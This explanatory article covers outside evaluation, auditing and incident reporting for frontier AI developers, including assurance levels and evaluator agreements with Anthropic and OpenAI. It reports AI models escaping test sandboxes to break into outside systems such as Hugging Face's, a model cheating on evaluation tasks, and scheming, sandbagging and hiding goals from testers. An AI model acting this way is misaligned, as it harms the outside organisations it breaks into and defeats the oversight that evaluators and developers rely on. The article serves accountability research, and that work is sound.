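# Third-party evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI developers

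## What outside evaluation and incident reporting are

Outside evaluation means that people who do not work for an AI company test its models or examine how it manages their risks. Incident reporting means that a company tells someone beyond its own staff (a regulator, an affected business, the public) when a model or a safeguard has failed. Both practices centre on a handful of frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on these firms, defines a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. It also counts a company as a frontier developer if it significantly extends what an existing frontier model can do. A company that only builds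 a product on someone else's model is not a frontier developer.

One reason for outside evaluation is that people who build a model together tend to share assumptions about it, so they can miss the same problems. Another is that they judge its safety while under pressure to release it. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an account of a workshop that October, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence says that in standard practice, "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

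### Who does the looking

Companies still usually test their own systems, and few people want to end that practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessments can complement internal testing but not replace it, because internal teams know their own systems deeply.

When a company invites an outside evaluator, it chooses the evaluator and decides what they see. The two sides usually negotiate a confidential contract from scratch, and Brundage and colleagues note that regulators and the public rarely see the terms. Government testers are often in the same position, with access to a model only because the developer agreed to provide it.

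California, New York and the European Union have passed laws to compel disclosure, which takes away a company's choice about whether to disclose. But compelled disclosure does not necessarily involve outside review. A developer can meet a duty to publish a document without anyone having checked its contents, which is why Brundage and colleagues treat published information as a baseline and auditing as the step that verifies it.

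Six evaluators recur throughout the field:

- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) are on track to lose control of them; METR lives mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it does accept free use of their models.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend; according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, it is now a public benefit corporation and is also building a tool for monitoring AI agents.
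- Transluce is a research lab that, as its founders wrote when they launched Transluce, builds open technology for understanding AI systems and steering them in the public interest.
- SecureBio specialises in biological risks, for instance whether a model could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government body that tests frontier models, sometimes before their release, and studies how to test them better.
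- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart and began as the US AI Safety Institute.

### From training to release

A developer first trains a model by having computers adjust billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and work through long tasks. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular moments. Before releasing the model to customers, the developer may use it in-house to write code or run experiments, which is called internal deployment. The developer then releases the model, usually with added safeguards such as refusals of dangerous requests, and continues to change the product afterwards.

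Outsiders could evaluate a model at any of these points. They could test checkpoints and inspect data from training, and read logs of what the model did for the company's own staff during internal deployment. In the last weeks before release, the developer can give them access to a nearly finished model, and after release anyone with an account can run tests. In practice, most outside evaluation has happened towards the end of this sequence. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and the few who got a model early rarely got it more than a few weeks before launch.

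The value of testing intermediate versions of a model depends on what the tester is looking for. Apollo Research argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it acts covertly with some skill and outsiders cannot read its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint may aim to scheme before it learns to hide that aim, so a tester with access to intermediate versions might catch what a test of the final one misses. Apollo concedes that this depends on whether scheming is much easier to spot midway through training, which is an empirical question, and that some scheming could evade detection at every stage.

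In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research points out that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo is asking for access that it would itself use, which is a reason to discount its argument somewhat, but its point about timing still holds.

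UK AISI has described a testing schedule based on changes in risk rather than the launch date. Evaluators would test a model during training when it passes the previous best on general benchmarks. They would test it again when the developer adds a significant feature after release, such as web search or the option for customers to fine-tune the model (train it further), and when outside research gives users new ways to draw out its abilities.

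### The working vocabulary

An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and study its responses. Some evaluations test what a model can do, such as whether it can hack, and others test what it tends to do, such as whether it lies. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a typical case from July 2026, in which Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage and compared it with pre-release checkpoints and other recent OpenAI models.

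An audit is narrower and harder. It is an independent check of a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, using information that the public does not have. The best early example is METR's 2025 review of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its own models might commit sabotage. METR looked at Anthropic's methods, its test results and its descriptions of its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues rank this among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels, an assurance level being how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves given the access and checking behind it. They also write that frontier auditing in their full sense does not yet exist. (Three METR employees are among the paper's many authors, so the praise is not quite disinterested, but the low ranking makes it modest praise.)

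Developers supply three kinds of document for auditors to check. A safety framework is a published policy on which risks the company measures and what safeguards each level of risk requires; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one. METR's *Featured Research* summarises its comparison of twelve of these policies, which found shared parts such as capability thresholds, protection of the model's parameters against theft, and safeguards on deployment. A system card accompanies a model and reports its tests and safeguards, as OpenAI's card for GPT-4 did in 2023. A risk report makes a written argument about the risks that the company's models and practices pose. Anthropic's report of February 2026 is an example, and METR reviewed its section on the risks of automating AI research.

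A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a model under test from affecting outside systems, but it can fail. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how Anthropic's Claude models got out of cybersecurity test environments onto the open internet and then into the real systems of outside organisations. That was an incident, an event in which a model or a safeguard fails and causes harm or a serious risk of it. It would have been a near miss, a failure that could have caused harm but did not, if a monitor had cut the connection as soon as the models found the gap, before anyone outside was at risk.

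The definition of an incident is not fully settled. The long glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* has entries for evaluation and audit but none for incident or near miss, and the public AI Incident Database covers a wide range of events. When Brundage and colleagues reviewed its 300 most recent entries, they found cases involving self-driving cars and a machine-learning textbook with invented citations. A company that promises to report "incidents" therefore commits to little until it specifies which ones. Near misses are the easiest to leave out, but *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that in aviation and nuclear power they often give early warning of a later failure.

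### From informal access to public pledges

Early evaluations explain much of the present suspicion of outside testing. In early 2023 METR, then a project called ARC Evals at the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release. METR later said that this was not an audit, though many people had taken it for one. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that the results would inform the decision to deploy. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the final version, which had improvements relevant to the abilities being tested.

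A year later, little had come of this. Zach Stein-Perlman surveyed the developers in May 2024 for AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023. Stein-Perlman could find only one recent case of a developer giving an outside evaluator a model before deployment. Google DeepMind had shared Gemini models with UK AISI, but it left the safety training in place and didn't allow fine-tuning. In its safety framework, DeepMind promised to "explore" how to involve third parties. OpenAI had said in February 2023 that independent audits before release were important and that it would say more that year, but as far as Stein-Perlman could tell it never really did.

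The companies could point to red-teaming, in which outside experts try freely to provoke bad behaviour. Stein-Perlman thought this a poor substitute for specialist evaluation. He roughly estimated that a red-teamer might spend ten hours with a model, whereas a specialist evaluator brings a suite of tests that took about ten thousand hours to develop.

He worked from public information, so he would have missed any private arrangements, and he had to correct the DeepMind entry after publication. Still, his account fits the dated list of assessments on METR's site, which has none between March 2023 and August 2024. A commenter under the survey relayed an objection from someone at one of the companies, who said that outside evaluators are very slow and that the company is far better at drawing out what its models can do. That may well be true, but the public would still have to take the company's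 word for what it found.

Flaw reporting was no better organised. At the October 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI describes, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that conventional security testing has rules about whom to tell of a weakness and when, but that he had no such procedure for AI. If he found a flaw in a model that many other companies had built on, it was unclear whom he should warn.

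Access widened from late 2024. Many OpenAI and Anthropic models appear on METR's list from then on, Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 before its public release, and the British and American institutes ran pre-release tests. METR's list also includes reviews of companies' risk assessments, starting in October 2025, and an August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Coverage stayed patchy. METR marks only three of its model evaluations as done without company involvement, all of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of any Chinese system before its release. They found that even at the American companies, evaluators seldom had more than a few weeks and often had only days.

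In January 2026 Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author and a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that presses for outside audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The larger push came after that summer's incidents. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or longer with access to its internal systems. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. At the end of the month executives of six companies signed a White House document. NPR reported that it signalled no government regulation for now and included a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Agreements with named evaluators followed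 in October and November, though the blogger Zvi judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's fell short of Altman's pledge.

It is still unclear when an outside finding changes what a developer does. The 2023 pilots had little chance of changing anything, because nobody had agreed that the results would affect decisions. Later cases look more promising. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests in which UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems that the developers then addressed before launch, and Patricia Paskov of AVERI described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a company decides whether to release a model. But a flaw that engineers can fix in time is probably easier to act on, because the launch still goes ahead. It is much harder for a company to act on a finding that would delay a model or prevent its release. Crediting outside evaluators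 with the result would also require knowing what the company would have done without them.

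## Deciding what to have assessed and how thoroughly

Anyone who commissions an outside assessment has to choose what it covers. Evaluators can assess what a model can do, what it tends to do, how well its safeguards hold, or how the whole company manages risk. Assessing one of these leaves the others unexamined, but people easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on the others.

### What to assess

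In a capability test, evaluators try to get the model to do something dangerous, such as write working code for a cyberattack. Success mostly settles whether the model has the capability, but if the model fails, the test may have measured the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide based on the practices of the Forum's member companies, warns that a hacking exercise may measure puzzle-solving, and that questions about pathogens may measure general microbiology. The evaluators may also lack the time or skill to draw the ability out, or the model may recognise the test and deliberately underperform (sandbagging), which O'Brien discusses in *Evaluation Awareness*.

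Tests of tendencies face a harder problem, because nobody can put a model in every situation it will meet. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls such tests proxies for that reason. Apollo Research (2026) argues that a model that can deceive and can tell when it is being tested might look harmless until its release. Tests can also overstate misbehavior. In one study, OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests helped somewhat in ranking models, though they gave a poor estimate of how often a model would misbehave.

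A test of safeguards applies only to the configuration that was tested. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company can change the risk without changing the model, by adding a tool, loosening a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model. Safeguards on a public product also don't restrain someone who steals the model's parameters and runs them elsewhere.

For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the company as the main unit and to examine its computing hardware and governance as well as its models. They call a conclusion about the whole that rests on a partial view an "abstraction error". For instance, an auditor might correctly find that a flagship chatbot is well controlled but never learn of an internal research model with much broader permissions. Hardware matters because a gap in the records of computing use may point to an undisclosed training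 run.

Company-wide assessments can also focus too much on paperwork, because governance produces a lot of it. A reviewer can confirm that a company ran every test its policy required before a release without learning whether the tests were any good. Brundage and colleagues recognise the general danger that auditors will examine what is easiest to read instead of what carries the most risk.

There is also a choice between checking the developer's own work and doing fresh work. The Frontier Model Forum calls the former confirmation, and divides it by method. Evaluators can rerun the developer's tests, which may expose coding mistakes or biased scoring. They can review the design of the tests, which may show that a test measures the wrong thing but will not reveal mistakes made while running it. They can also trace the developer's reasoning from results to conclusion, which the Forum calls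 holistic review. Fresh work means that outsiders bring their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. (The Forum also lists a third use of outsiders, as extra hands or specialists for the developer's own testing, which isn't really a check on the developer.)

The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, and that models near one might need independent methods too. This is somewhat circular, because often the only evidence that a model is far from a threshold is the developer's own testing, which the assessment is meant to check.

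### Four levels of assurance

Once the subject of the audit is chosen, the next decision is how much the auditors will verify for themselves. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels. A high level does not mean a good result, since an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Level 1, limited assurance, covers one system and takes a few weeks to a few months. Auditors query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. They also interview key staff and receive an organisation chart and written statements from the company, which they take largely at face value. They can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard methods, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They can't detect deliberate concealment, or even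 unintentional differences between what the documents describe and what staff do.

At level 2, moderate assurance, an audit takes at least months, and auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They see samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, information on past incidents and the company's unredacted safety arguments. They interview staff from several departments, rerun a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. This is enough to catch negligence and some mild deception, such as cherry-picked test results. Auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that their samples are typical, so they would miss an undisclosed training run or a long-running cover-up.

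Level 3, high assurance, removes the need for most of that trust. The lead auditor stays for years and can examine any system or decision. The auditor also has full access to the models' parameters and training data, and continuous access to internal messages about safety. Someone other than the company pays for the audit. Auditors should detect most concealment, including major secret training runs, if the accounting of computing use is good enough. A company could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring equipment itself, as could several parties by colluding.

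Level 4, very high assurance, assumes a well-funded adversary who will cheat at every opportunity. Several audit teams work independently, using tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. They aim to detect even fairly small hidden training runs and secret copies of a system with the safeguards removed. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Auditors at this level still cannot detect a wholly new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

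They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A leading company might be, for example, one that produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best. In January 2026 they judged level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They thought that with heavy investment level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but marked both dates as uncertain. They roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, about $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for anything higher.

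Many people want audits because they don't trust the companies, yet both recommended levels rely on the company not actively lying. A level 2 audit would be useful to someone who suspects a developer of carelessness, but the levels needed to address suspected fraud do not exist yet.

As of December 2025, practice fell short of even this modest target. Brundage and colleagues found only a few very recent assessments that reached level 1, which they described as the peak of current practice. Evaluators mostly tested models and seldom examined safeguards or safety culture. They assessed systems at a single point in time, and companies often updated those systems without having them reassessed.

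METR has since gone further at Anthropic. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, one METR assessment drew on employee interviews and internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that six METR staff now had broadly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. The duration and the interviews resemble level 2, but the 11-week assessment covered only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so it was much narrower than an audit of the company.

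### When to start

Apollo Research said of the Hugging Face break-in that a test of the final checkpoint comes too late for harm that arises in training or internal deployment. Even a good test of the finished model would also have come too late for an incident described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test that its operators believed was cut off from the internet.

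Developers have reasons to refuse earlier access. Details of a training run are among their most valuable secrets, and Brundage and colleagues note the worry that an auditor who works for several companies may carry information between them. Apollo Research responds that an outsider could review the sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. It concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than any outsider could learn, but argues that finding out how scheming emerges takes separate expertise, which one evaluator can build up and use at several companies. Apollo says this works only if such assessments become normal practice, so a single cooperative developer could not make the arrangement worthwhile.

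Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators, too, need secrecy, because their results mean little unless the test questions stay private. Early access probably makes this harder, because a developer that sees the questions while a model is still in training could train on them, even by accident. Technical methods can hide each side's secrets from the other. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried one that runs the evaluation inside protected hardware, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials involved only small systems outside production.

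Testing a model during training also adds labour. Results from a checkpoint halfway through training do not carry over to the model that customers receive, so the later tests are still needed.

Given these drawbacks, the case for earlier access is strongest at the start of internal deployment. The model is then doing real work, often with broad permissions, and the developer has a version stable enough to test. Routine outside testing of every checkpoint is much harder to justify until someone shows that scheming is easier to spot midway through training. UK AISI's idea of testing when risk changes is a reasonable compromise. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for the whole company, with a deep review of governance once or twice a year, extra reviews after events such as a training run or an incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily.

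The Frontier Model Forum says that reviewing the design of tests is most valuable at the start, while the developer can still change them. This early review takes few resources because it requires documents but no access to an unfinished model. The Forum leaves the timing of all other assessments to developers, who are to bring in outsiders when this is most likely to produce "meaningful test signals".

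### Reviewing a company's own risk report

An evaluator can also start from the developer's risk report and look for weak steps in its argument. This takes far less time than building an independent case. But the developer then chooses which risks are covered, so the evaluator may miss a danger that the developer's staff never considered.

METR has done this repeatedly for Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) received both redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed with the conclusion.

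METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, is more detailed. A small team began work on 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft two weeks later. The team read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the full report, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR found the redactions mostly reasonable and said the redacted text had little influence on its conclusions.

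METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It rated each supporting claim separately and was less convinced by some of them. It marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from its testers. Its main reason was evaluation awareness, because Anthropic relied on artificial scenarios and had not analysed in depth how often the model recognised them as tests or how it behaved when it did. METR had also caught the model cheating on METR's own tasks in 19 runs, compared with five for the previous version, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

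The other major disagreement concerned capabilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher. None of the 16 believed it could be made to do so within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR could not tell how much pressure the follow-up had put on them.

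In the private correspondence, some of Anthropic's answers resolved METR's objections. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on covert sabotage that had probably made the model look more capable than it was. After that, METR was slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

In May, METR (2026) was harsher about a different Anthropic argument, that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or weaker Anthropic models causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence again included a staff survey, and the survey summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because of information that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own test results.

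Later reviews dealt with Anthropic's August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi discussed METR's findings under the heading "Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November, as part of the 11-week assessment. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can check little of the reasoning behind the wider assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative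 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR has generally faulted Anthropic's arguments but accepted its conclusions, partly because it had other evidence. In its Opus 4.6 review, METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers who see a risk report before the model is released don't have that evidence, so they would have to rely much more on arguments that METR found weak.

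### An example: "our monitoring covers all internal use"

A developer's claim that its monitoring covers all internal use of its models is worth checking. In the Opus 4.6 review, for example, METR advised Anthropic to raise its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, from 10% to closer to 100%.

The claim is too vague to audit as it stands. Staff use of a coding tool clearly counts as internal use, but training runs, automated tests and agents started by other agents might count too. "Covers" could mean that the company stores a transcript, that a program scans it the next day, or that a filter can stop the model before it acts. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists monitoring after the fact separately from measures that block an action. Once the developer has defined both terms, the evidence might look like the examples in the table below. Brundage and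 colleagues do not discuss this claim, so the table applies their general descriptions to it.

| Level | Evidence the auditors need | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A written description of the monitoring; a list of the models and tools it applies to; the company's figure for the share of sessions it scans; an interview with the person in charge | The list may be incomplete, and staff may not follow the description |
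| 2 | Sessions that the auditors pick from several teams and trace through the monitoring system; records of computing use to compare with the list of tools; past incidents that the monitoring missed; planted misbehaviour, to see whether anything flags it | Teams or tools outside the sample may go unmonitored, and the company may be hiding a system |
| 3 | A full account of computing use, matched against the monitoring logs; automatic alerts when a model runs unmonitored; freedom to inspect any system and read relevant internal messages | Someone may have tampered with the monitoring, or several parties may be colluding |
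| 4 | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; surprise inspections; rewards for staff who report unaccounted computing; several independent audit teams | Someone may have found a method of evasion that the designers did not foresee |

The word "all" causes most of the difficulty. A single unmonitored session disproves the claim, so level 2 auditors could well refute it. To confirm it, they would need a complete count of internal use, which is available only at level 3, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that anyone can carry out a level 3 audit yet. A developer would do better to make a narrower claim that auditors could check now by sampling, such as that it scans 95% of coding sessions within a day.

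Even a careful company can miss incidents if its list of what to check is incomplete. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it disclosed three break-ins. In August, while staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that it had missed a set, which contained the fourth break-in, the January case. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

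## Choosing evaluators and agreeing access, payment and publication

After its 2023 pilots, METR wrote that it had no formal arrangements with AI companies and no commitments from them on access. By November 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and several other evaluators had their own. The terms of these agreements determine what an evaluator can find and how much of it the public can read.

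### From the September pledges to actual terms

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised embedded evaluators on generous terms. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and Altman promised "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the companies asked for more control in private. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that people working inside their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the sources said Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October, at least with some evaluators.

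Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports, only the redaction of confidential information. Reuters' sources are anonymous and may have had a stake in the talks, but Anthropic's answer confirms part of their account, because the right to approve new evaluators' reports gives it control over their publication.

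Reuters described three tiers of access for evaluators that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. The top tier adds access close to an employee's, and only METR's six-person team is in it so far. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after its current review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

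OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces its answers. The table compares OpenAI's agreements with Anthropic's. The information on Anthropic comes from Reuters, and the information on OpenAI comes from the parties' own posts, including Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and those that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes.

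| Developer and evaluator | Task | People, time and access | What the evaluator may not publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Material in narrowly defined categories that Anthropic redacts; METR may dispute the redactions in public |
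| Anthropic and SecureBio | Review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Limited access for a narrow review | Anything that Anthropic has not approved |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information that OpenAI redacts; anything learned from staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
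| OpenAI and Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, unpaid; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Any result about a model used only inside OpenAI; non-public information that OpenAI redacts |
| OpenAI and METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring is agreed provisionally | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that one run | Confidential information that OpenAI redacts |
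| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, in Goodfire's words | Confidential information that OpenAI redacts |

(Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which the model earns a reward for succeeding at a task.)

### Choosing the evaluator and its staff

In all of these agreements, the developer chose its own evaluator. Some choice is reasonable, because few organisations have the skills and the developer must share confidential information with the one it picks. But the developer can also avoid evaluators known for harsh reports, or choose one that doesn't specialise in the area where the company is weakest.

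Evaluators are less free to criticise developers because they depend on being invited back. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". After investigating the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. They also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but they stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

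To detect this, readers would have needed to know who else had asked to do the work and who could veto whom, in addition to the report's findings. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce has promised to say which requests for access OpenAI refused. It would help if Transluce also said whether OpenAI had rejected any of its staff.

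Companies have also discussed stopping evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would make leaks to a rival less likely, but it would also shrink a very small pool of evaluators and prevent them from applying what they learned at one company to the next. Anthropic and OpenAI both have agreements with METR, which suggests that this idea has not prevailed.

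### Payment and other business

Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which will cover only its computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR takes no payment from AI companies either. However, OpenAI has compensated some outside assessors with funding or subsidised computing. OpenAI says payment never depends on whether the results are favourable, according to Stan Ventures, a marketing site.

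That assurance deals with the crudest problem, but an evaluator whose fee is the same either way may still want another contract, and a developer that pays directly benefits from that. (Experiments in other industries have tested how much it matters who pays the auditor.) An evaluator that refuses developers' money has to find funding elsewhere. In December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) was still looking for philanthropists to commit recurring seven-figure sums, and said that fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time. A nonprofit can probably afford six unpaid weeks at one company, but permanent teams at several companies would be much harder to fund.

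An evaluator's other business with a developer can matter more than the evaluation fee. Anthropic and Accenture run a joint business group under a December 2025 partnership, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Faculty would fail that test because Accenture is its parent company, however careful Faculty's own staff were.

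Goodfire is a less clear case. Zvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. An evaluator that has helped to debug a training run is badly placed to tell the public that the run was unsafe. Its published report might contain plenty of technical findings but no verdict on the developer.

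### Systems, documents and time

Evaluators have long had limited access and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it does not define the term.

A developer that restricts access protects its secrets and also makes it less likely that anyone will find something embarrassing. The evaluator can still report the problems it finds, but it can't conclude much from finding none, because there may be problems in what it did not see.

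OpenAI's agreement with METR shows how this works. Within the chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. But OpenAI decided that the first phase would cover only its largest reinforcement learning run, so METR could find that run clean while a smaller one went wrong. In a footnote that Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes, OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was "less expansive" than what METR had proposed. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.)

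Apollo's assessment is broader and will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claim about internal use is the hardest to check from a selection of records, for the same reason that "all internal use" was so hard to audit. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

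Too little time can harm an evaluation as much as too few documents. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face break-in, but spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

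Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* described an earlier pilot, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

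Even a team with broad access may be too small to use it. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of inspectors that regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that this comparison counts against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that six people will spend most of their capacity just keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have asked for. Both views can be right if the team's role is to investigate a few questions well, as METR did in its narrow 11-week assessment at Anthropic.

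A good report states how much evidence the evaluators had. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) separately assesses whether Anthropic provided adequate information for each of its major claims. If a report has no such assessment and concludes only that the evaluators "found no evidence" of a problem, readers should ask how many models and transcripts the evaluators had access to, and for how many weeks.

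### Conversations with staff

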